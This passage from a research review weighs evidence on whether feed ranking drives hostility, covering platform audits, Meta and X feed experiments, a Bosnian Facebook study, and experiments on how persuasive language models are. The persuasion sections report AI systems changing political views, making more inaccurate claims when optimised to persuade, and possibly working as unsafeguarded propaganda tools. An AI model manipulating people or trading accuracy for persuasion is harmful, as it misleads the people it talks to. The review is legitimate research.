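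Tweets in the ranked feed were 0.47 standard deviations (SD) angrier than those in the chronological feed, and political tweets were 0.75 SD angrier. Reading the ranked feed's tweets also left users feeling worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 SD. Overall, users slightly preferred the ranked feed's tweets, by 0.06 SD. But although the ranking selected political tweets that held users' attention, users valued them less than the political tweets in the chronological feed, by 0.18 SD.

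Milli and colleagues also tried ranking the same tweets by what users said they wanted. The resulting feed contained less anger and hostility overall, but nearly all of the reduction came from removing attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. If the same holds for ethnic hatred, ranking by what users say they want would do little to protect a minority that most of them dislike.

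The ratings record how people felt just after reading each tweet, so they can't tell us whether the feeling lasted.

### Audits of X and TikTok since 2024

A newer audit of the same platform gives similar results. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days, starting on election day in November 2024. A language model controlled each account, using a description of an imaginary American to decide whether that person would like each post, follow its author or ignore it.

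Toxic posts made up about 4 in every 100 posts in the chronological feed and 5.4 in the ranked one, an increase of 39 per cent. Posts that set groups against each other were 32 per cent more common in the ranked feed, at 18.5 in every 100 compared with 14. Some of the difference comes from the ranked feed's wider pool of posts, which includes accounts the user does not follow, rather than from ranking itself. Hostile posts are also not necessarily extremist. Whittaker (2022), in *Recommendation Systems and Extremism*, notes that an earlier study of Twitter found no evidence that the platform amplified far-right or far-left groups more than centrist ones.

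Studies of TikTok have produced conflicting results. *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (Ibrahim et al., 2025) reports 323 experiments with sock puppet accounts. Accounts that started with Republican videos received about 12 per cent more content from their own side than accounts that started with Democratic videos.

Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, found a lean in the other direction, against the right. They gave each account an interest in one contested topic, then had it browse for up to an hour a day for about two weeks, liking videos that matched its views and any about cooking. Accounts interested in American politics got a feed that was 60 to 80 per cent political and mostly agreed with them. Accounts that liked both sides received more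 videos opposing the right. The researchers suggest that news events may explain this.

TikTok seems to treat conspiracy theories and disputed science differently from party politics. It showed the eight politics accounts 5,117 political videos in total, but it showed the eight vaccine accounts only 126 videos about vaccines, and their feeds gradually filled with cooking videos. An audit of one subject therefore doesn't reliably show how TikTok treats another.

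Comparing view counts can mislead even with a lot of data. Ibrahim and Girmay (2026), in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, recorded the views of 2,753 political videos every hour to test whether TikTok was suppressing one side of a dispute. The usual analysis found a gap in reach that chance would produce less than once in 10¹⁴⁰ tries. But the half-million measurements came from only 67 accounts, and 99 measurements of the same video are not 99 independent observations. When the researchers compared accounts instead, the gap disappeared.

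### The case for demand

In their Nature review *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) argue that public debate greatly exaggerates the role of algorithms. They conclude that most people see little false or extremist content, while a small fringe with a strong appetite for it sees a great deal. Russian trolls' posts made up 0.004 per cent of what Americans saw in the Facebook news feed, despite alarm over reports that they had reached up to 126 million Americans before the 2016 election. On Twitter, 1 per cent of users accounted for 70 per cent of exposure to Russian influence accounts.

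If demand is the main cause, people who lose one source should move to another. Budak and colleagues cite the closure of Parler, a social network popular with the far right, after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. Its users turned to similar sites, and their overall consumption of fringe content did not noticeably fall. Their review also draws on randomised experiments in which changing the feed had little effect on political attitudes.

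In *Scapegoating the Algorithm*, Williams applies this argument to America's political troubles as a whole. He points out that polarisation began to rise decades before social media, and that between 1996 and 2016 it rose most among older Americans, who used social media least. He also asks why false beliefs are more common on the American right if platforms use the same algorithms for everyone. He accepts that platforms may amplify fringe voices and make radicalisation easier, but doubts that they are the main cause of the country's problems.

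One possible answer to his question about the right is that the same algorithm can affect two groups very differently. In Morosini and colleagues' audit, X's ranked feed increased toxic posts by 80 per cent for left-leaning accounts and had no clear effect on right-leaning ones. Because the increase was on the left, this result does not itself explain false beliefs on the right.

Demand and ranking are also hard to separate over time, because a subscription that looks like a free choice may have begun with a recommendation years earlier. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that YouTube could have made some of their participants more resentful before the 2018 survey. Even so, on YouTube since 2019, demand explains more of the extremist viewing than the recommender does. Reordering suggestions would have little effect on fans who subscribe to a channel or arrive through a link, while removing the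 channel would at least make them look elsewhere.

### Earlier years, other countries and the small exposed group

The evidence that viewers' own demand explains their exposure to extreme content comes mostly from the United States, after the platforms had changed their systems. In 2019 YouTube changed its recommender and claimed that watch time from recommendations of borderline content and harmful misinformation had fallen by half. Nobody outside the company can recreate the older version to check what it did. Whittaker reviewed 15 studies with data from 2013 to 2020. Ten found some promotion of extreme content, but several of the more recent studies did not.

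Researchers know far less about other countries. One study in Whittaker's review found that YouTube was more likely to recommend Islamic State videos in Arabic than in English. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), a rare audit from outside the West, used sock puppets on computers in Kyrgyzstan, but it covers colonial content on YouTube, not incitement. Budak and colleagues expect more false and extremist material where platforms make less effort to limit it. They report that in 2020 only 13 per cent of the hours Facebook spent finding, labelling and removing misleading content went to countries outside the United States. American browsing records from 2020 are therefore weak evidence about Facebook in Myanmar in 2017.

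Extremist content can be dangerous even if few people see it. Attackers are rare too, and a few people who watch hours of extremist video a week may matter more than millions who see a hostile post now and then. Budak and colleagues agree, and describe the research linking social media to hate crime as "worrying evidence". They want platforms and researchers to measure exposure among extremist fringes as well as for the typical user. The typical user's exposure would stay the same even if the heaviest viewers saw twice as much.

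## Randomised experiments that changed people's feeds

Randomised experiments isolate the effect of ranking better than any other studies, because researchers can give similar groups the same platform and change only how it selects and orders the posts they see. These experiments end with surveys about politics and feelings towards opponents, and none of them measures violence.

An experiment of the usual size is too small to measure effects on violence. The German records that Jiménez Durán and colleagues analysed contain 10,080 anti-refugee incidents over four years, in a country of about 82 million people. If a different person committed each one, about three people in 100,000 attacked each year. A typical large feed experiment follows about 23,000 people for three months. At the German rate, such a group would contain 0.2 attackers on average, so the researchers would probably see no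 attacks, whether or not the feed affected violence.

### Meta's experiments during the 2020 election

In 2020 Meta and a team of outside academics ran a set of experiments on Facebook and Instagram users in the United States. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that 14.6 million people saw an invitation at the top of their Facebook feed, and 193,880 of them, or 1.3 per cent, agreed to take part. The changes to participants' feeds lasted three months, from late September to late December, and the researchers surveyed participants before and after the presidential election.

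In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned some participants to a chronological feed, the most familiar alternative to ranking, and left the rest with the platforms' algorithms. The sample consisted of about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram (Princeton School of Public and International Affairs, 2023).

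People with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms. On Facebook, the share of uncivil posts in their feeds fell by almost half, but the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds. The chronological feed had no significant effect on political knowledge, on polarisation over issues, or on affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other.

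*Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) describes another experiment, which removed all reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. Participants saw less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and knew less about current events. This trial came closest to the subject of violence because its surveys included questions about support for political violence. Iyer reports that removing reshares had no detectable effect on the answers. This is evidence against a broad change in attitudes to violence, although the average could stay the same while a few people became more willing to hurt someone.

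In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) tried to weaken "echo chambers", in which people hear mainly from their own side. For a random half of 23,377 Facebook users, they pushed down everything from friends, pages and groups that seemed to share the user's politics. The table compares how the three changes affected what people saw.

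| Facebook feed | Posts from like-minded sources (%) | Posts from sources on the other side (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Usual ranking | 53.7 | 20.7 |
| Chronological | 48.1 | 18.7 |
| Usual ranking without reshares | 51.1 | 19.7 |
| Like-minded sources pushed down | 36.2 | 27.9 |

Nearly half of what people saw in the chronological feed still came from their own side. Most of it therefore reached them because of their existing friends, pages and groups, although ranking may have influenced those connections in earlier years.

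Reducing like-minded content by a third had no measurable effect on eight sets of attitudes, including affective polarisation, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on any of the eight. None of the 272 subgroup effects they tested was statistically significant.

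### What the null results rule out

These results are strong evidence that a three-month change to the feed did not alter the average American volunteer's politics. They are much weaker evidence about ethnic hatred, because the experiments hardly changed how much of it people saw. In Nyhan and colleagues' trial, posts with slur words made up 0.034 per cent of what the comparison group saw and 0.030 per cent of what the treatment group saw. At about 260 posts a day, that is one such post every 11 days compared with one every 13 days. Even if slurs have a large effect on readers, a reduction this small would not show up in a survey.

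The researchers divided people by ideology, political sophistication, digital literacy and what they had seen before, but did not look separately at those who already hated a minority. Such people may also have been among the 98.7 per cent who didn't sign up.

The trial only reduced like-minded content, because increasing it might have harmed people. Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that an increase could have a larger effect than a reduction, and that their design cannot measure how years of using Facebook had already affected people's views.

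*Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026), a later paper from the same project, tested a more extreme change, a cut of about 70 per cent in exposure to sources that repeatedly published misinformation. It again found no measurable effect on attitudes. Most people had seen little of this material beforehand, and a small group had seen most of it.

University of Technology Sydney's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) objects that 12 of that paper's 30 authors are current or former Meta employees, and that the measurements relied entirely on Meta's tools. The academics took no money from the company and had the final say over the text. Michael Wagner, whom the project appointed to evaluate its independence, called the studies rigorous but said Meta had "set the agenda" and described the arrangement as "independence by permission".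 Meta has also changed its policies since 2020, and it ended third-party fact-checking in the United States in April 2025, so the paper's intervention is no longer possible there.

### The emergency ranking changes

Facebook changed its ranking during the experiments. Around the election, the company introduced 63 of its "break the glass" measures, some of which made news from untrustworthy sources less visible. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that these measures altered the feed that Guess and colleagues had compared with the chronological one.

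The original study reported that the ranked feed contained 40.9 per cent less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed. This may not mean that Facebook's algorithm normally protects people from misinformation. Using separate data from Meta on links to news sites, Bagchi and colleagues found that the untrustworthy share of news views dropped by about 24 per cent in a period that overlapped with the experiment.

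As a rough calculation, suppose that 100 of every 2,000 posts in the chronological feed came from untrustworthy sources. The ranked feed would then have contained 59. If the emergency measures had lowered that number by 24 per cent throughout the trial, the normal algorithm would have shown 78. That is still 22 fewer than the chronological feed, but only about half the reduction of 41 measured in the study.

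The true correction could be smaller or larger. The measures cannot have affected the first weeks of the experiment, before the election, so their average effect over the whole trial was probably less than 24 per cent. But false stories about the election may have surged in November, in which case the measures removed more than the figures suggest. The two teams also used different definitions, since Bagchi and colleagues relied on ratings of news sites, whereas the original study counted any post by a user with two or more reports for misinformation.

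Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that the results might have differed with another ranking system. That caveat is a reasonable defence of their method, but it would not have told readers that the system changed halfway through. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, part of a later exchange with two of the project's academics, complains that none of the original publications explicitly mentioned the emergency measures.

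The criticism affects the findings about exposure more directly than the null results on attitudes. But the attitude results also come from comparing a chronological feed with an algorithm that Facebook had changed, for part of the study, to make feeds calmer. Facebook's ordinary ranking might have had a greater effect.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

X offered users both a ranked feed and a chronological one, so researchers could run an experiment without the company's help. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid American users to use only one of the two feeds, chosen at random, for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. A total of 4,965 people completed the final survey, and about 85 per cent said they had mostly or always used the assigned feed.

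Before the experiment, 76 per cent of participants had used X's default ranked feed and 24 per cent had used the chronological one. The researchers could therefore measure the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

Switching on the algorithmic feed moved opinions on policy and current events by 0.12 SD towards conservative positions (95 per cent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). If opinions follow a bell curve, the average person who switched ended up more conservative than about 55 per cent of those who stayed with the chronological feed. Among those who switched, 25 per cent considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who did not switch, and 41 per cent had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 33 per cent.

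Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on these opinions. About three times as many people were in this part of the experiment, so a lack of data does not explain the result. Neither change affected which party people supported or how they felt about the other side.

The algorithm raised the share of conservative posts in people's feeds from 14.6 to 17.1 per cent, and that of liberal posts from 32.0 to 33.0 per cent. Posts from political activists became more common, while those from news organisations fell from 27 to 11 per cent. Elon Musk need not have ordered the political tilt, because an earlier study, cited by Gauthier and colleagues, had found that Twitter's ranking favoured right-wing content before he bought the company.

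### Why switching off did not undo the effect

Gauthier and colleagues explain the difference through the accounts that people followed. When people switched the algorithm on, X showed them posts by conservative activists, and some users began to follow those activists. The chronological feed also shows posts from followed accounts, so these users would not get their old feed back by switching the algorithm off.

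The team tested this by looking at what participants' chronological feeds would have contained at the end of the trial. Among people who had started with the chronological feed, conservative accounts supplied about 60 per cent more of its posts for those assigned to the algorithm than for those who were not. People who switched the algorithm off kept following much the same accounts as before.

This could also explain Meta's null results. If Facebook's ranking had already influenced which pages people followed, three months of chronological order would not have reversed that. But nobody has tested the effect of introducing ranking to Facebook users who had not been using it, and it could be larger or smaller than on X.

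Following new accounts can't explain the whole change in opinion. The share of people who followed at least one conservative account rose by only 3.7 percentage points, while negative views of Zelensky rose by 7.4 points. Some people must have changed their minds without following a conservative account for the first time. They may have kept their new opinions simply because people don't return to an old view as soon as they stop hearing arguments for a new one.

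The main result depends on about 1,200 people, the minority who had been using the chronological feed. They were slightly older than the other participants, more of them had been to university, and they used X more for news. The researchers found the same pattern after adjusting for these differences, but they could not adjust for traits they had not measured, such as a desire for control, which might lead someone both to avoid the algorithm and to react differently to it. The data on followed accounts cover fewer than half of this group.

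The effect appeared mainly among Republicans and independents, although the algorithm increased the conservative share of political posts more for Democrats. This suggests that the feed mostly strengthened views people already leaned towards. The experiment is good evidence that a ranking system can influence opinion, and it supports part of the threat model in which someone biases a shared system. It doesn't show that the feed made anyone more willing to attack an opponent, and even dislike of opponents did not increase.

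### Moving hostile posts up and down

Changing the whole feed alters many things at once, which may hide any effect of hostile posts. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed only the position of hostile posts. Their study, published in *Science* in 2025, involved 1,256 people who used X for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign.

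The participants installed a browser extension that intercepted the feed before it reached the screen. A large language model identified posts that expressed partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes, and the extension moved them down for some people and up for others. The other posts stayed in X's order. The researchers could therefore change the ranking of a real feed without access to X's software.

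Seeing fewer of the hostile posts made people about two points warmer towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 to 100, and seeing more made them about two points colder. Milli and colleagues had already found that ranked tweets worsened such feelings immediately after reading, but people in this trial used X as they normally would, with the altered feed, for ten days.

The experiments changed different things, which may explain why this result differs from Meta's null results. Nyhan and colleagues pushed down all posts from like-minded sources, including family photographs and jokes, so uncivil posts fell only from 3.15 to 2.81 per cent of the feed. Piccardi and colleagues targeted hostile posts directly. So a feed full of attacks on the other side makes people somewhat more hostile, but having many friends with similar politics in it may do little harm.

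A change of two points is small, and ten days is too short to tell whether it would fade or grow. The change was also in feelings about American parties, whose supporters can dislike one another intensely without considering violence. Still, this is the most direct experimental evidence that ranking hostile content higher makes people feel more hostile, which is one of the steps by which recommendations could lead to violence.

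The method also frees researchers from depending on the platforms. Joshua Tucker, a leader of Meta's 2020 project, and Jenny Allen wrote a commentary on the experiment, *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, 2025). It explains that experiments on a platform's features have generally required the company's cooperation, which is rare. However, while the extension could reorder the posts that X sent, the researchers could not change how X chose them.

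### Leaving Facebook in Bosnia

Only one of these experiments took place in a country with a recent history of ethnic killing. In *Testing the effects of Facebook usage in an ethnically polarized setting* (2021), Asimovic and colleagues asked a random group of Facebook users in Bosnia and Herzegovina to deactivate their accounts for a week in July 2019. They chose the week when the country commemorates the 1995 Srebrenica genocide, in which Bosnian Serb forces murdered about 8,000 Bosniak men and boys.

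People who left Facebook for a week ended up with lower regard for other ethnic groups than people who stayed, although the researchers had expected leaving to improve attitudes. The effect seemed to be worse in places where almost everyone belonged to the same group. For someone in such a town, Facebook may be one of the few places to meet people from other groups. Leaving it during a week of mourning and argument could mean hearing only from neighbours, family and local media.

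This result counts against the view that social media always makes ethnic hostility worse. But leaving Facebook removes friends, groups and news along with the ranked feed, so the result shows the effect of access to Facebook as a whole. A different ranking might have improved attitudes further or damaged them. The experiment also lasted only a week, and average regard for other groups is a poor guide to what the most hostile people might do.

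Similar experiments in the United States had different results. Gauthier and colleagues note that deactivating Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarisation. In a larger trial in 2020, part of Meta's project, some users left Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the election. Leaving Facebook appeared to lower support for Trump, but the result did not meet the researchers' own standard for significance. The effect of leaving probably depends on what people see on the platform and what they turn to instead.

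The Bosnian finding and the Russian study of VK could both be right, even though the Russian study found more private hostility to other ethnic groups in cities with more users. That study compared cities after years of different use, whereas the Bosnians were existing Facebook users who gave it up for a week. If a network had changed someone's views over ten years, a week away from it probably wouldn't change them back.

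### Effects that individual trials miss

Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025) argue in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* that this is a general problem with experiments on social media. Such experiments assign individuals to different conditions for a few weeks or months, but the public worries about effects on whole societies over years. Bak-Coleman and colleagues think that trials of individuals will usually underestimate these effects.

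Participants' feeds still depend on what other people see. Meta's like-minded trial involved 23,377 of Facebook's 231 million US users at the time, or about one in 10,000, so almost all of a participant's friends kept the normal algorithm. When those friends reshared a post the algorithm had shown them, it could also appear in a chronological feed. Someone with that feed was still partly reading what the algorithm had selected, which would make the two groups more alike. Statisticians call this interference or spillover.

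Some effects also pass from person to person. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite an American experiment in which Facebook showed users a message that let them announce they had voted and see how many others had. The message led directly to about 60,000 extra votes, but another 280,000 came from those users' friends, so counting only the people who saw the message would have missed more than four-fifths of its effect.

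Small effects on individuals could therefore matter. Nyhan and colleagues calculated that their trial could detect an effect on affective polarisation of 0.019 SD, so they would probably have missed one of 0.015 SD. If friends multiplied that effect as much as they did in the voting experiment, it would reach 0.085 SD. But hostility may not spread the way turnout did, because people who see hatred from a friend may argue with it or leave rather than copy it.

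Withdrawing a cause may not reverse its effect, a property called hysteresis. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare the usual design to testing a language-learning app by asking experienced users to stop for a week. The users would remain almost as fluent, but that would not show that the app had taught them nothing. The asymmetric result on X fits this explanation, although differences between the people who had chosen each feed may also have contributed.

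Short trials can even suggest the opposite of the long-term effect. A smoker who quits for two weeks may become irritable and gain weight, while the benefits take much longer to appear. Over time, a recommender can also learn from a person's clicks, change that person's tastes through its suggestions, and then learn from the new clicks. Researchers who begin an experiment after years of this will record the resulting tastes as the user's own.

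These are good reasons not to treat the null results as proof that ranking is harmless, but they don't show whether the trials missed any effects, or how large those effects might be. If ranking had no effect on individuals, Meta's trials would also have produced null results, and there would be no effect for friends to amplify. Experiments can also overstate how much an intervention does across a whole platform. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite the warnings that users add to misleading posts on X. These work well in experiments, but a model of how posts spread predicted that they would reduce exposure very little, because influential accounts reach most of their audience before a warning appears.

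They propose combining methods that depend on different assumptions. If trials, natural experiments and models of how behaviour spreads all agree, a flaw in one of them is less likely to explain the result. There is no such agreement yet for violence. The studies of hate crime in Germany, Russia and the United States measured attacks without isolating the effect of ranking. The feed experiments did isolate it, but they did not measure attacks.

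### Randomising whole communities

A trial can reduce spillover by assigning groups of connected people to the same feed. In this design, called graph cluster randomisation, a computer divides the network into clusters with many friendships inside them and few between them. It then assigns each cluster a feed at random, so people mostly have the same feed as their friends. The platforms have long used this method to test their own products, according to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, but Meta's project with academics assigned people individually.

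Towns would be natural clusters for a study of violence, because police and monitoring groups record where attacks happen. The German figures, about 2,520 anti-refugee incidents a year in 4,466 municipalities, give an idea of how large such a trial would need to be. Suppose a platform ranked posts expressing hatred of refugees lower in half of the municipalities and kept its old ranking system in the rest. If the change had no effect, each half would have about 1,260 incidents a year.

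If incidents occurred independently, chance would typically make the two totals differ by about 50. A ranking system that prevented one attack in ten would make a difference of about 126, which the trial would probably detect. One that prevented one in fifty would make a difference of 25, too small to distinguish from chance. Real attacks come in waves and one can inspire another, so a real trial would need more places or more time. Some spillover would also remain, because people have friends in other towns and follow national pages.

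Such a trial would measure violence directly, so it could detect an effect even if the new ranking disrupted coordination without changing opinions. It would have to last for years and include new users to detect slow effects too. Researchers could also study the introduction of a new ranking system, since removing an old one may not reverse its effects.

Only a platform could run the experiment at this scale, but it could do so without exposing anyone to extra hatred. When Facebook planned to use its emergency settings across a country, it could turn them on first in randomly chosen towns and compare the number of attacks there with the number in other towns before extending the settings to the rest. If the settings work, even a short delay could lead to deaths, so the company would have to introduce them everywhere at once when violence seemed imminent.

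## Experiments on how far language models change minds

Chatbots make it easier to test one link in the causal chain, the effect of exposure to particular content, because researchers can tell a model what to argue and then measure what its readers believe. These experiments provide little evidence about access or ranking, because the researchers choose the subject and pay people to have the conversation.

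### The standard design

A participant first rates their agreement with a statement, such as "The US minimum wage should rise to $15 an hour", from 0 (strong disagreement) to 100. The participant then discusses the statement in writing with a language model that the researchers have told to argue for one side, and rates it again. A control group chats with a model about something harmless, such as whether cats or dogs make better companions. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings afterwards.

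Researchers often call the points on this scale "percentage points", so they are easily mistaken for the share of people who changed sides. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a conversation about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. It moved the average answer by 0.49 points on a five-point scale, or about 12 points out of 100. On a single question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, it raised the share of people on the model's side by 21 percentage points. The effect was 0.36 SD. These numbers all describe the same conversation, so an effect of 12 points in one study and 21 in another may be equally large.

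### What makes a model more persuasive

In the largest of these studies, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 models argue for positions on 707 British political issues. The study collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 people, though the accepted manuscript wrongly gives the first figure as the number of participants. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, although participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid. Across the versions tested, the average effect was 9.4 points out of 100.

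The researchers varied the models, their training and their instructions to see what each contributed.

| Change | Effect before the change (points) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in the model's first stage of training | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o as of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 8.6 | 3.5 |
| Picking the reply with the highest predicted persuasiveness: open Llama models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
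| Picking the reply with the highest predicted persuasiveness: commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 8.5 | 0.4 |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message: GPT-4o | 6.1 | 2.9 |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message: GPT-4.5 | 6.9 | 3.6 |

Larger models were more persuasive when the researchers gave them all the same later training. Among AI companies' own products, size predicted persuasiveness poorly. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which are probably much larger. It also beat the older GPT-4o by 3.5 points, slightly more than the gain the study estimated from a hundredfold increase in computing power. The two versions of GPT-4o are apparently the same size but had different later training.

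Hackenburg and colleagues tried two ways of training models to persuade. Having Llama models imitate the 9,000 most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment made no clear difference. The method that worked better used a second model, trained to predict how much a reply would change a person's view. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the system sent the one with the highest prediction. A recommender ranks posts in much the same way, but this system also writes the candidates and selects for changed opinions instead of clicks.

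With this addition, the smallest Llama model in the test became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Anyone can download and modify such a model, so a group could use one to spread propaganda without a leading company's cooperation or safeguards.

Personal information made the models only slightly more persuasive. The researchers gave models a person's initial rating and written reasons, and in some versions also nine facts such as age and party, but no method added more than one point. This counts against the argument that AI propaganda is newly dangerous because it can be tailored, although a company with years of someone's messages would have far more information than the researchers used. The comparison also leaves out the tailoring that happens in any conversation, since a model without a profile still answers the person's objections.

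A 200-word written message had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation. A month after talking with GPT-4o, people retained 36 to 42 per cent of the initial change, or three to four points.

All the models in the study date from May 2025 or earlier, so by December 2026 they were at least a year and a half old.

### Facts, volume and accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues tested eight instructions for making a model persuasive, and telling it to use facts and evidence worked best. Moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's values, did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Deep canvassing, in which a campaigner listens and exchanges personal experiences, also did worse. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* describes such results as a challenge to decades of campaigning built on fear, anger and hope.

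Models tended to be more persuasive when they made more checkable claims, by about 0.3 points per additional claim, but a larger share of those claims were wrong. Overall, 81 per cent of claims were accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, accuracy fell from 78 per cent to 62 per cent when the researchers told it to use information.

They also estimated that combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would have an effect of 15.9 points on average, and 26.1 among people who disagreed at the start. Such a model would make 22.5 claims per conversation, of which nearly seven (30 per cent) would be inaccurate. The average across the study was 5.6 claims per conversation, of which about one (16 per cent) was inaccurate.

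The inaccurate claims may be a by-product and not the reason people change their minds. Telling a Llama model to make up information did not make it more persuasive, though this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The study also found no sign that, for a given number of claims, inaccurate ones worked better.

A companion study in *Nature* by Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) found that models could change support for candidates in elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The models were less persuasive when the researchers forbade them to use facts.

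However, using facts may not be the best approach for every model. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models with either a plain instruction to persuade or the information instruction from the *Science* study. On average, the two worked equally well. The information instruction made Claude Sonnet 4.5 slightly more persuasive, but it cut GPT-5's effect from 20 percentage points to 11. Chen and colleagues also suggest that forbidding facts, as Lin's team did, may make a model worse at conversation in general.

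In the transcripts, citing sources and numbers had no clear association with persuasion. Urging people to act, for instance by calling a politician, had the strongest association, perhaps because the models suggested action mostly to people who were already changing their minds.

### Advertisements and human experts

Chen and colleagues compared chatbots with campaign advertising in August 2025, using 12,988 American participants and four models: Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4. One issue was whether immigrants without legal status should qualify for the lower college fees that state residents pay. An advocacy video of 30 to 60 seconds raised the share in favour by 13.5 percentage points, and a conversation with a chatbot raised it by 20.3.

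The comparison on the minimum wage is less reliable because the video failed to play, so the researchers used the result of an earlier study, adjusted for differences between the participants. They estimated an effect of 5.9 points for the video and 13.6 for the chatbots. Lin and colleagues had also found larger effects than those of video advertisements, but their figures for the advertisements also came from experiments with other participants.

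These figures compare one conversation with one viewing. The median conversation lasted seven turns, and the chatbot wrote 614 words, far more than a person would normally say in a 60-second video. A campaign can also show its video to people who would not choose to discuss politics with a chatbot.

In a second experiment in November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most persuasive model, at 18.7 percentage points. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 came next, and Grok 4 was last at 11.8. All four models were about a year old or older by December 2026.

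A 2025 meta-analysis by Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel combined earlier studies and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between people and language models, though results varied with the model, the subject and the design of the conversation. But Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI was clearly more persuasive than even expert humans. They ran their experiments between October 2025 and May 2026 with models that included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20. Participants discussed British policy issues by text, without knowing whether their partner was a person or an AI.

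| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The canvassers had typically already held about 10,000 conversations. The 56 debaters, four of them world champions, chose the issues and spent an average of eight paid hours preparing. For the coaching, 43 of them studied how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's view, and what the AI would have written in their place. No individual's estimated effect was higher than the AI's average.

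Speed and length seem to explain the AI's lead. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while a debater needed about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit reduced the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12, but it also left less room for explanations and examples, so the test does not show how much the drop in claims mattered by itself.

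The AI's effect in these experiments was about 13 points. Models in the *Science* study averaged 10.6 points with the same kind of instruction. Differences in the issues could explain some of the gap, so newer models may be only modestly more persuasive.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, most of the effect had faded. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

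The human persuaders were also strangers to the people they wrote to. In Rwanda, the local leaders who recruited killers did so face to face, and people knew them and sometimes feared them. Writing more persuasively than a stranger is weak evidence that a chatbot could replace such a leader.

Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, tested whether people resist arguments from a rival country's AI. In the experiment, 403 Americans debated GPT-4o, which was labelled as either an American or a Chinese chatbot. Participants who saw the Chinese label trusted the chatbot's intentions less before the debate, but their opinions changed about as much as those of participants who saw the American label. Telling people where a chatbot comes from may therefore do little to protect them from foreign propaganda.

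### Tests of the newest models

Experiments with people take months, so developers also use automated tests. Typically, a model tries to persuade another model, or software scores the model's arguments. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran nine such tests on 15 models, including the 2026 models Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests' persuasiveness rankings were only weakly related, with an average correlation of 0.25 between pairs of tests, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. Claude Fable 5.1 came first in two tests and last in another.

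Refusals account for some of the disagreement. Capable models often refused the manipulative tasks, and the researchers scored each refusal as zero. A low score can therefore reflect refusals rather than a lack of persuasive ability, and the same model might persuade more effectively if someone removed its safeguards.

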